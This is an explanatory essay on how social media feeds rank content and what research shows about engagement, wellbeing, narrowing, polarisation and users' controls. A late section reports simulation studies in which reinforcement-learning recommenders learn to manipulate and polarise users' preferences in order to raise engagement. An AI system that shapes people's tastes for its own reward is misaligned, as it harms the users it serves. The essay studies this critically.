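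X has gone further. In 2023, when it was still Twitter, it became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* As Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, X added the working weights of its current system to its public code on August 13, 2026. The system predicts about 60 responses to each post. These are some of the August weights, most of them from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code:

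| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people did, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as some readers concluded by dividing 234 by 0.5. If the model predicts a 0.1% chance that Ana will report a post, the post loses 0.234 points in her feed, about as much as a 47% chance of a like would add. Reports are so rare that they would hardly affect the order if their weight were small.

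Viewing time has a very low weight. An expected 125 seconds on a post adds as much to its score as a like predicted with certainty, although the real balance also depends on how large each prediction usually is.

The weights also determine how much X relies on the social graph. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. If two people follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20.

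X keeps changing these numbers. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick tracked the weight of "Not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December. Because the weight of a like also rose, to 0.708, the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79. A user who pressed the button in both months could not have noticed either change in the app.

### How longer sessions can leave people worse off

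A company could choose its weights with good intentions and still harm its users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a party host whose guest keeps eating potato chips. The host sees the empty bowl and refills it, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. Refilling the bowl might have been right if it had held salad.

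Their mathematical model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current video. System 2 thinks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as what the user really wants. With probability p, a video appeals to system 1 and the user automatically watches the next one. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to leave.

While System 2 is still interested, it gets an average value v from each video, and after each video it stays interested with probability q. Watching each video also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time.

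A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts an average of 1/(1 − q) videos, and each is worth v − W to the user. System 2 then wants to stop, but system 1 keeps the session going for an average of p/(1 − p) more videos, each of which costs W and gives nothing back:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the welfare of a visit would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all.

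Suppose that for Carla v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and that the platform can change only p, by choosing videos that are harder to stop watching.

| p | Average videos per session | Carla's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that judged videos by session length would keep raising p until Carla was about to quit, at which point the app would be worth nothing to her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only p varies. The company would see its figures improve steadily until she suddenly stopped using the app.

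The platform could not have detected the problem from session length. If it had instead found videos that kept Carla interested for longer, raising q to about 0.93 while p stayed at 0, her sessions would again have averaged 14 videos, but her welfare would have been 7 instead of 1.

Compelling videos can also be better videos. Suppose v rises along with p, from 1.5 to a maximum of 1.9. Carla's welfare then peaks at 6 when p is 0.5 and a session averages 11 videos. Sessions continue to lengthen until p is about 0.9, when they average nearly 19 videos and her welfare has fallen to zero. Welfare therefore rises with engagement only until p reaches 0.5, and the platform can't tell from session length when that happens.

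These results depend on several assumptions:

- The platform observes behaviour but not welfare. It does not have to be greedy, and in the model it is trying to make users happy.
- Carla can estimate what a visit will be worth, including the time she will waste. If she underestimated that time, she might keep coming back at a loss.
- Videos vary at random around the same average, whereas a real feed adapts as she watches.
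- Watching does not change what she wants later, although real feeds may have that effect.
- System 2's wishes are the ones that count.

The last assumption is the most open to dispute. Carla might be glad she spent an hour on silly videos that she would never have planned to watch, and it isn't obvious that her plans should count for more than her enjoyment.

The model shows mathematically that maximising engagement can harm users. How often it does depends on how many of the videos people watch are like potato chips, which people keep eating even when they would rather stop, and that number has to be measured with data on viewers.

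### Asking people about the posts they were shown

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares what Twitter's feed selected with what users said they wanted, using data from 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten posts in the engagement-ranked timeline and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

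Overall, participants rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary, and a difference of 0.2 usually counts as small.) But they rated the algorithm's choices of political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's posts also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24.

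Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked timeline. But people rated the two feeds almost the same. One would expect this if some of the extra engagement came from posts that people reacted to but didn't want.

Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten posts each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and partisan hostility than the algorithm's timeline, mostly because it left out posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's timeline, so people apparently wanted less hostility only toward their own side.

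This last result is less certain than the others. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had selected half of them for engagement. Friendly posts from political opponents may have been too rare to include. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They rated posts on a mostly text platform, and the gap might be larger or smaller for short videos.

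A later study helps explain the gap. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 personal values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and compared their answers with the values expressed in each person's Following and For You feeds. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), posts from followed accounts reflected the values users reported, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with them.

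Replies seem to have been the main reason. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts they disagreed with, and the algorithm appeared to learn more from replies than from likes. This isn't proven, because the study observed feeds without changing them. But X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, also said that predicting replies had contributed most to "ragebait". He said that X had recently given that prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. The boost appears to be the higher reply weight for people who follow each other, although in the published weights the increase is 15 points, or four times the usual weight. X has not released data on the effect. If Bier is right, X removed much of the problem by changing one weight, without improving the model's predictions of people's behaviour.

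### Meta's interest survey

A platform can also use viewers' survey answers in its ranking formula. In January 2026, Meta described the User True Interest Survey model for Facebook Reels. During randomly chosen viewing sessions, Meta asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a five-point scale.

Very few views come with a survey answer, so Meta uses the answers it has to train a small model that predicts what viewers would have said about other videos. The model's inputs include the main ranking model's predictions, information about the video and the viewer's past behaviour. In effect, it learns which combinations of watching, liking and sharing go with real interest. Because some kinds of people are more likely to answer surveys than others, Meta corrects the data for this difference.

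The model's prediction then becomes another term in the value formula, giving videos that score high a modest boost and moving those that score low down. Meta also uses the predictions in retrieval, so that more videos matching a person's interests reach the ranking stage.

Meta compared the model with its earlier rules for inferring interest from behaviour:

| Measure | Earlier rules | Survey model |
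|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of supposed matches that viewers confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of true matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: share of all judgments that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

When the earlier rules identified a video as a match for someone's interests, that person agreed less than half the time. The new model is clearly better, but more than a third of its matches are still wrong.

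In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Some of that improvement was to be expected, because Meta had trained the model to predict answers to much the same question. The 5.2% rise in total engagement is more informative, although Meta doesn't say which actions it counted. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure.

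### A question about coming back

Other researchers at Meta compared this question with two alternatives in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues), a paper for a 2026 conference on social media research. They collected between 58,000 and 77,000 answers to each question in 18 countries. The surveys appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones people had skipped.

The researchers then tried to predict whether each person would return to watch videos the next day. Their basic model used 28 days of past activity, that day's activity and other facts about the user and the video. They added the answers to one survey question at a time to this model. As before, an AUC of 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is a perfect ranking.

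| Survey answer added to the model | Correct predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 83.0 |
| How likely the person was to come back to the platform for similar posts | 83.0% | 86.0 |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% | 82.8 |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% | 83.8 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. It helped most with people who had left little evidence of their tastes, raising AUC for them from 63 to 70.

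Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict the answer to that question for any video and used it to adjust the ranking. They raised a video's score if the predicted probability of a positive answer was above 0.76, lowered it if the probability was below 0.38, and otherwise left it unchanged. Over 14 days, presses of "Not interested" fell by 2.6% and reported content fell by 1.36%. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large as the increase.

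The drop in "Not interested" presses suggests that the change also removed some videos people disliked. But the winning question measures something closer to the company's goal than to the user's. A party guest who can't stop eating chips might truthfully say they are "very likely" to come back for more. The question about whether a video was worth the time comes closer to measuring system 2's judgment, and it did not help to predict who would return. Answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so planning to come back usually went with finding videos worthwhile. The paper doesn't separately examine the cases where the answers disagree, although those matter most for the potato-chip problem.

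The weak result for the interest question and Meta's report that its interest survey improved retention can both be true, though they seem to conflict. One answer about one video may be a poor predictor of whether Carla will open the app tomorrow, but a feed that uses thousands of such answers to choose better videos may bring more people back. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day visits and a two-week test don't establish that users benefit in the long run.

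### Does attention count as a choice?

Critics of attention-based feeds argue that a feed that learns from reflexes bypasses people's ability to approve or refuse. Ana knows she is making a choice about her feed when she follows a potter, but Carla may not be choosing anything when she watches the diet video, and the system can use her viewing in ways she would reject if asked. The objection would hold even if the feed's predictions were perfect, because predicting that Carla will watch is different from having her agreement.

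Defenders of inference doubt that what people say is a better guide to their preferences than what they watch. People asked about their tastes may describe the tastes they wish they had. Someone may ask for documentaries but choose comedy every night, and a feed full of documentaries would suit that person badly. Lists of friends and follows can be just as misleading when they are out of date or kept up out of politeness. Watch history at least shows what people spent time on.

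The surveys are good evidence for the critics' claim that attention is often a misleading sign of what people want. When Meta's earlier rules identified a match with someone's interests, they were wrong more than half the time. Twitter users wanted the political posts its algorithm chose less than those they would have seen in date order. But the same users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, which they would not have done if it had mostly shown them things they regretted.

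The defenders' doubts about surveys apply more to broad questions, which invite idealised answers. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults said they wanted news feeds to be balanced, trustworthy and informative, though some also wanted entertainment. Few people would say they want biased or inaccurate news. The values questionnaire that Epstein and colleagues used also invites idealised answers. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found no correlation between the order of posts in an engagement-ranked feed and their order when participants chose which values to promote, but this doesn't show how happy participants would have been with the values-ranked feed after a month.

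Answers about a particular post that someone has just seen are harder to dismiss. Milli and colleagues and Meta both asked people for such answers. Participants could still say what sounded respectable, but they were judging a real post instead of describing their ideal feed, and they did not have to predict their own behaviour.

The evidence on follow lists is mixed, perhaps because people use them differently on different platforms. Facebook friendships record whom people know, and time spent on Facebook barely changed when Meta showed users more or fewer friends' posts. On X, people often follow strangers for what they post. The accounts users followed there reflected their stated values, but Milli and colleagues' participants rated recent posts from those accounts a little lower than the algorithm's choices.

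An impulsive act does not always go against a person's considered wishes. Some people who reply angrily to a politician may think that arguing back is worthwhile, and the participants who rated hostile posts about their opponents favourably did so in a survey, with time to think. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the values study built a browser extension to re-rank feeds by users' stated values, and that they worry such feeds could just echo people's tastes. A feed may have to trade off respecting what people endorse against exposing them to other views.

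Companies have a reason to favor the stated preferences that also increase use. Meta says that every use of its interest model that it tested and deployed improved retention. It doesn't say whether it tried other survey questions that made people happier but less likely to return, or what it did with them. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment in which a browser extension removed hostile political posts from some people's X feeds. Those people spent slightly less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. A company that accepted only changes that increase use would have rejected this one, whatever its users said about it.

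These surveys also give individual viewers very little control. Carla can't volunteer an answer about the diet video, because Meta picks at random which sessions include the question. If she is asked, her answer is one of thousands that train a model for everybody. To object to that particular video, she has to press a button or, on some apps, write an instruction to the feed.

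## How recommendations and viewing habits reinforce each other

A short-video feed learns mainly from what people watch, but they can only watch what it shows them. If it shows more cooking videos, people will finish more of them, even if their interest in cooking hasn't grown. A platform that treats those extra views as a sign of greater interest will then show still more cooking videos, creating a feedback loop.

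Suppose Dan, a new user, finishes 60% of the gaming videos he sees and 50% of the food videos. His feed starts with half of each. After that, each topic's share of the feed equals its share of the videos he finished in the previous round. If the first round has 100 videos, Dan finishes 30 about gaming and 25 about food, so gaming gets 30/55 of the next round, or about 55%. If a is gaming's current share, then

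next a = 0.6a / (0.6a + 0.5(1 − a))

Each round multiplies the ratio of gaming to food by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. After ten rounds the ratio is 1.2¹⁰, about 6.2 to 1, and gaming fills 86% of the feed.

Exploration weakens the loop. If the platform always splits 20% of the slots evenly between the two topics, the rule becomes

next a = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6a / (0.6a + 0.5(1 − a))

| Rounds completed | Gaming's share without exploration | Gaming's share with 20% of slots split evenly |
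|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 54% |
| 5 | 71% | 62% |
| 10 | 86% | 65% |
| 20 | 97% | 66% |

Dan's tastes never change, but after ten rounds without exploration, 88% of the videos he finishes are about gaming. Anyone reading his history would think he cared about little else. The platform could avoid this mistake by comparing finishing rates, which stay at 60% for gaming and 50% for the other topic however many videos it shows of each. But if it always chose the topic with the higher rate, it would show only gaming. How much the feed narrows therefore depends on the platform's rule as well as Dan's tastes.

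### Three claims that people often merge

Critics of recommendation feeds make at least three claims: the feed narrows, it moves toward more extreme or harmful material, and it changes what the person wants. Dan's feed narrows, but that doesn't mean the gaming videos become more violent or that he comes to like gaming more than he did before.

To show that a feed narrows, researchers have to track its mix of topics over time and compare it with the feeds of accounts that behave differently. To attribute the narrowing to the recommender, they also need to know what the user would have watched without its recommendations.

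To show that a feed leads users to extreme or harmful material, researchers must rate each video's content and find that the ratings worsen over a session or over weeks. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "filter bubble" for a feed that offers more of the same content and "rabbit hole" for one that offers increasingly extreme versions of it. The European Commission also uses the term "rabbit hole" in its case about TikTok.

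Experiments with scripted accounts can't show whether a feed changes what people want, because the accounts have no tastes or opinions to change. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign real people to different feeds and measure their tastes or opinions before and after.

### How quickly TikTok's feed narrows

*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from the summer of 2024 with 42 scripted accounts that appeared to be in the United States. Each was assigned an interest in gaming, food or both, and most watched about 3,000 videos over roughly a week. A language model read each video's description and hashtags to judge whether it matched the account's interest. If it did, the account liked the video, replayed it up to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise, the account moved on after 5–10%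 of the video had played.

| Interest | Average number of videos before matching ones became much more common | Matching videos as a share of all videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67% |
| Food | 140 | 52% |
| Both | 93 | 67% |

For most accounts, the increase began within the first 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of browsing. That fits the donated histories that Vombatkere and colleagues studied, where personalisation stabilised after about 100 videos.

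The feeds did not converge on a single subject. Even for the gaming accounts, about one video in three was still unrelated to gaming. The next video was about gaming 68% of the time after a gaming video and 67% of the time after an unrelated one. By then, one more gaming video made almost no difference to what came next, which suggests that the feeds had settled on a mix and were no longer narrowing.

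The accounts interested in both gaming and food treated the two subjects identically, yet 49% of the videos they received were about gaming and only 18% were about food. Dan's feed tilted toward gaming because he finished more gaming videos, but a difference in viewing cannot explain this gap. Baumann and colleagues suggest that TikTok may have more gaming videos to offer or may classify them more easily.

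They also found that accounts with more matching videos saw fewer different hashtags, with a correlation of −0.92 among the gaming accounts. Part of this correlation is expected, because videos on one subject tend to repeat the same hashtags. TikTok removed the accounts that had no assigned interest, so the researchers had no neutral feed for comparison. They used each account's early videos and the feeds of accounts with the other interest as baselines instead.

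### Why a script may exaggerate the loop

A gaming account in this audit liked and replayed every matching video and followed its creator. Matching videos made up about two-thirds of what the account was shown. The real users in the donated TikTok histories liked and followed far less often. Even if TikTok's website missed some of the account's likes and follows, the replays alone gave TikTok a much more consistent signal than most people give.

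People also get bored. Suppose Dan's finishing rate for gaming videos falls by half a percentage point for every point that gaming gains above half of the feed. Once gaming reaches 70%, he finishes only 50% of those videos, the same as for food, and gaming's share stops growing even without exploration. A script that keeps liking gaming clips at the same rate, even after thousands of them, doesn't reproduce this effect.

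Scripts can also understate the loop. A week is short compared with the years some people spend on TikTok, and a fixed rule about gaming does not imitate how someone in a bad mood may seek out more intense videos. Still, the 200-video result is best read as a measure of how quickly TikTok responds to a very clear and consistent signal.

### Polarising subjects

Baumann and colleagues studied gaming and food, which are harmless subjects, so they could not test whether feeds move toward more troubling material. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) covers four divisive subjects: the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change and US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison. The study's 68 accounts first searched for videos on their assigned subject and then used the For You feed for up to an hour a day, most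 of them for 15 days. A language model read each video's description and a transcript of its sound. The accounts watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched their subject and their side of the argument, and skipped nearly everything else after a second or two.

Thirty-two of the accounts began with equal numbers of cooking videos and videos on a polarising subject. The two subjects soon made up about 70% of the feed, but nearly all of those videos were about cooking. After three days the researchers had the accounts search for and watch 25 more videos on the polarising subject, with little effect.

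Another 32 accounts, eight for each polarising subject, began with that subject alone, although they also watched and liked any cooking videos that turned up.

| Subject | Videos on that subject in the feeds of all eight accounts |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

The climate accounts had almost nothing to like except cooking videos, so the loop worked against the polarising subject and cooking came to dominate their feeds. The feed offered more and more flat-earth videos at first, but cooking overtook them after five days. Only US politics stayed ahead of cooking throughout.

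Popularity alone does not explain these differences, since hashtags about vaccines are about as common on TikTok as those about US politics. TikTok may limit subjects that attract misinformation, but an outside audit cannot confirm that. The script also contributed to cooking's larger share of the feed. A real person preoccupied with vaccines might skip the recipes, and TikTok would then have had to recommend something else.

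Pecher and colleagues also checked whether the feed pushed accounts toward one side of US politics. Accounts that began with one side kept receiving mostly that side, with no drift either way. Four other accounts watched both sides equally, and their feeds leaned heavily toward left-wing videos and moved slightly further that way over nine days in January 2026. This is weak evidence of a lasting tilt, because there were only four accounts and the political news was dramatic during that period.

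*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier audit that found a tilt in the other direction. In each of 323 runs, a new account watched up to 400 videos favouring one party on its first day, then watched the For You feed for six days. Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than accounts that started with Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side, most of it attacking Democrats. Differences in likes, views and other visible engagement did not explain the gap, and Ibrahim and colleagues could not determine what did.

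Political videos became much more common after the first day and then declined, but stayed more common than on neutral accounts. Recommendations also became more one-sided as the election approached. But the researchers created new accounts every week, so this trend came from changes in TikTok or in what people were posting, not from a feedback loop building up within any one account.

Both audits recorded which side a video took, but not how extreme it was. They would miss a feed that offered more and more extreme videos from the same side, so they provide better evidence on narrowing than on rabbit holes.

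### Teenagers and harmful videos

For *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), Xue, Corso and colleagues registered ten accounts in Italy as 13-year-olds and ten as adults just over 18. Each account scrolled through 88 videos a day for four days without liking or searching for anything. The researchers used a language model to assess from each video's description whether the video broke TikTok's rules on subjects such as self-harm, disordered eating and dangerous challenges.

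It labelled fewer than 10% of the videos harmful in both groups, with medians of 2.3% for the teenage accounts and 3.4% for the adult ones. But the figures for two of the teenage accounts were about 14% and 25%. When one account from each group searched for words related to harmful subjects, about 28% of each account's results were labelled harmful.

These figures are rough. Human reviewers checked 100 videos, half of them from searches, and agreed with only 59% of the model's "harmful" labels. They found harmful content in 41 of the 100, which suggests that the model also missed many harmful videos. They judged 26 of the 50 videos shown to adult accounts harmful but only 15 of the 50 shown to teenage accounts, so TikTok's protections for teenagers may do more than the automatic labels indicate.

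The test also leaves out the feedback loop between recommendations and viewing habits, because the accounts treated every video alike. It measures only what TikTok shows a passive new user, not what a 13-year-old who lingers on diet videos would see. Xue and colleagues cite a study with less favorable results for the platforms. In that comparison of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, Eltaher and colleagues found that accounts registered as 13-year-olds encountered harmful videos more often and sooner than accounts registered as older users.

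Some evidence from real users suggests that certain sensitive subjects persist in feeds. The Washington Post analysed the viewing histories of nearly 900 American TikTok users and found mental health videos "stickier" than many other kinds, including videos about politics, cats and Taylor Swift (FlowingData, 2025). Watching one brought more of them, and they were harder to get rid of afterwards. This may reflect the viewers as well as the algorithm, since someone going through a depression has reasons to keep watching that a casual viewer of cat videos does not.

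### How much comes from the viewer

If an audit finds that a feed shows partisan videos to a partisan account, the recommender may have made that person's viewing more partisan, or the person might have found the same videos, or worse ones, without it. To separate these explanations, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues copied the viewing histories of 125 real Americans, including many heavy viewers of far-right channels (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, 2023).

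For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same evidence about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top suggestion beside the current video, another took a random suggestion from that list, and the third took a random video from the homepage.

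On average, the three accounts that followed YouTube's suggestions watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the person's viewing. The gap was small for people who mostly watched centrist channels and largest for those who watched the most far-right material. If the recommender had been pulling these people toward the extreme, the accounts that followed its suggestions would have watched videos that were more partisan than the copying account's.

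In another experiment, accounts played 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to videos from a moderate viewer's history. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the list beside the video after 30 to 40 moderate videos, whether the account had started with 30 videos or 120. The homepage changed more slowly, especially for accounts that had started with 120, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones.

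This is strong evidence that YouTube's suggestions weren't driving most partisan viewing in 2023. The recommender may still have influenced these people, because their histories already included videos that YouTube had suggested, and years of suggestions may have helped form their tastes. The experiment also covered YouTube on desktop computers, after the company had changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce extreme content. A desktop viewer can search, follow a link from another site or choose among thumbnails. In Shorts or For You, the viewer mostly chooses between staying and swiping, so their choices have less room to differ from what the feed offers. TikTok may also take longer to stop recommending videos based on a viewer's past preferences, which *When 'For You' Isn't For You* tested directly.

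### Whether the feed changes opinions

Liu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and used it in four experiments with a total of 8,883 Americans. In three of them, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four suggestions, up to a total of five videos. Three of the four suggestions took the same side as the last video for some people, while the suggestions were evenly split for others. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before watching and immediately after.

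The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with balanced suggestions, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. On an opinion scale from 0 (the most liberal answers) to 1 (the most conservative), the few clear effects were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05, both in the same experiment.

The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage without choosing what came next, as in YouTube Shorts. The videos either stayed about equally extreme or became more so. The increase made no detectable difference, although moderates moved somewhat toward whichever side's videos they saw. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's real suggestions after an extreme video were slightly more moderate, so they had to construct the increasingly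 extreme sequences themselves.

Sessions averaged 23 minutes, which is far longer than in most persuasion experiments but far less exposure than a year of daily use. The researchers say they can't rule out effects that build slowly or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Opinions on gun control may also be harder to shift than a teenager's ideas about dieting.

Experiments in live feeds have lasted longer. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes one that greatly reduced the posts people saw from politically like-minded sources. These sources did not seem to be polarising people, even though like-minded friends, pages and groups supplied most of what active American users saw. A social graph can therefore produce a narrow feed too. Milli and colleagues cite another study of Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithms had no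 significant effect on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months.

Changing the tone of a feed has had a clearer effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tested this by moving hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. People's feelings toward the other party shifted by two points on a 100-point scale. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thinks this helps reconcile the evidence, because the experiment changed how much hostility people saw, whereas experiments that change which side people hear from often have little effect. The shift is small, and nobody knows whether it would last or keep growing.

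None of these experiments measures how creators contribute to the loop. If angry videos rank higher, creators may make more of them, which would change everyone's feed, including the control group's.

### Systems that could gain by changing preferences

The experiments so far treat changed tastes as a possible side effect of recommendation. Some researchers worry that a recommender could also learn to change people's tastes because doing so increases its reward.

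Suppose a system has ten videos to show Dan, and he finishes half the videos in his current mix, so he would be expected to finish five. The system could instead start with three angry political clips, which he would finish only 30% of the time. If seeing those clips raised his completion rate for such videos to 80%, and the other seven videos were also angry political clips, the expected total would be 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.5. A system that learns to maximise the total over all ten videos might therefore show him the political clips, while one that maximises only the chance he finishes the next video would never start with them, because 30% is less than 50%.

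Companies increasingly train recommenders for long-term results with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines "user tampering" as such a system manipulating people's opinions or preferences to increase later engagement. In the paper's causal model, a recommendation can change a person's interests, which affect how the person responds to later recommendations, and those responses determine the system's reward. An algorithm can learn to exploit this effect without anyone programming it to. In the paper's simulation, a standard algorithm consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations and then serve them matching political content.

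In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared recommenders that maximised immediate engagement with others that maximised it over a longer period. They represented each simulated user's preferences as a list of numbers that could change in response to what the user saw. They scored the chosen items by both the user's current preferences and their initial ones.

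| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but it changed users' preferences so much that its choices had no value when judged by their original preferences. The short-term recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, though less strongly, so avoiding long-term training would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. The penalty largely prevented the shift but reduced the long-term system's engagement by about 30%.

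A change in taste can be welcome, as when a video gets someone interested in pottery. Carroll and colleagues therefore also compared each user's preferences with those the user would have developed under random recommendations. They admit that this baseline only roughly approximates natural change.

Both simulations show that a recommender can learn to shift users' preferences if those preferences change in the way the researchers assumed. Carroll and colleagues deliberately made some tastes more rewarding for the recommender than others, so that it would benefit from shifting users toward them. They wrote in 2022 that the extent of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured", and none of the experiments on real people described here has shown a deployed feed learning to do it.

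The Chinese app's bedtime campaign is the closest thing to a live test of the loop. It seems to have changed what people watched for weeks afterwards, but the app may simply have updated its estimate of tastes they already had. To test whether recommendations change tastes, a platform could give two random groups different recommenders for several months, then give both groups the same feed and see whether they still chose different videos. To show user tampering, the platform would also have to establish that the recommender had learned to cause the difference because it increased engagement.

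## What happens when users try to correct the feed

Suppose Carla wants to stop seeing diet videos. She can swipe past each one, press "Not interested", block the word "diet", choose to see less of a topic in the settings, or reset the feed. These controls act on different parts of the recommender, and diet videos can come back in a different way after each one.

| What the control changes | Examples | How the subject can return |
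|---|---|---|
| One prediction | Skipping a video, pressing "Not interested" | Carla finishes a similar video, which counts as evidence of interest |
| A filter | Blocked keywords | A video uses other words |
| A stored interest | Topic sliders, an editable list of interests | Other evidence outweighs the lower setting |
| The whole history | Resetting or refreshing the feed | Carla's new viewing resembles her old viewing |

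When a user skips a diet video or presses "Not interested", the model gets evidence about that one video and has to infer whether the user objects to diets, the presenter or the music. Platforms may also treat the two actions differently. Kuaishou, for example, counts explicit dislikes, but not skips, against a video.

A filter removes videos regardless of what the model predicts, but only if it recognises them. According to Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026), TikTok added filters in 2025 that also catch related words, so blocking "remodeling" also blocks "renovation".

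TikTok's topic sliders date from 2024 and cover broad subjects such as sports, travel and food. A food slider would be too broad for Carla, who still wants recipes. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) points out that TikTok says its topic controls do not eliminate a subject entirely.

A reset discards the useful inferences along with the unwanted ones. After a reset on Instagram, Carla would still follow the same accounts, and her recommendations would begin adapting to what she did next. If her habits hadn't changed, her old recommendations might soon return, since most of the scripted accounts in Baumann and colleagues' study had skewed feeds within 200 videos.

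### Testing TikTok's "Not interested" button

*When 'For You' Isn't For You*, the audit by Levi Kaplan and colleagues at Northeastern University, measured how skipping videos and tapping "Not interested" affect the feed in TikTok's mobile app. It covered cooking, fitness and sports betting content.

The researchers wanted to know how one account's feed would have changed if they had used the account differently. They built up a viewing history on one account that showed a particular interest, gave several new accounts the same history, and then used each copy differently. In a preliminary check, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original did.

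To create the interest, an account searched for its subject and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on its subject to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. A comparison account skipped everything.

| Subject | Share of the feed for the interested account | Share for the account that skipped everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
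| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |

In a small test on cooking alone, Kaplan and colleagues then compared three ways of behaving over the next 200 videos, with two copies for each. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the copies that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from the share in a feed with no history of interest in cooking.

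The copies that used the button watched each cooking video before pressing it, so the press outweighed a view that would normally have counted as interest. Each copy pressed the button on only about ten of the 200 videos (4.75%).

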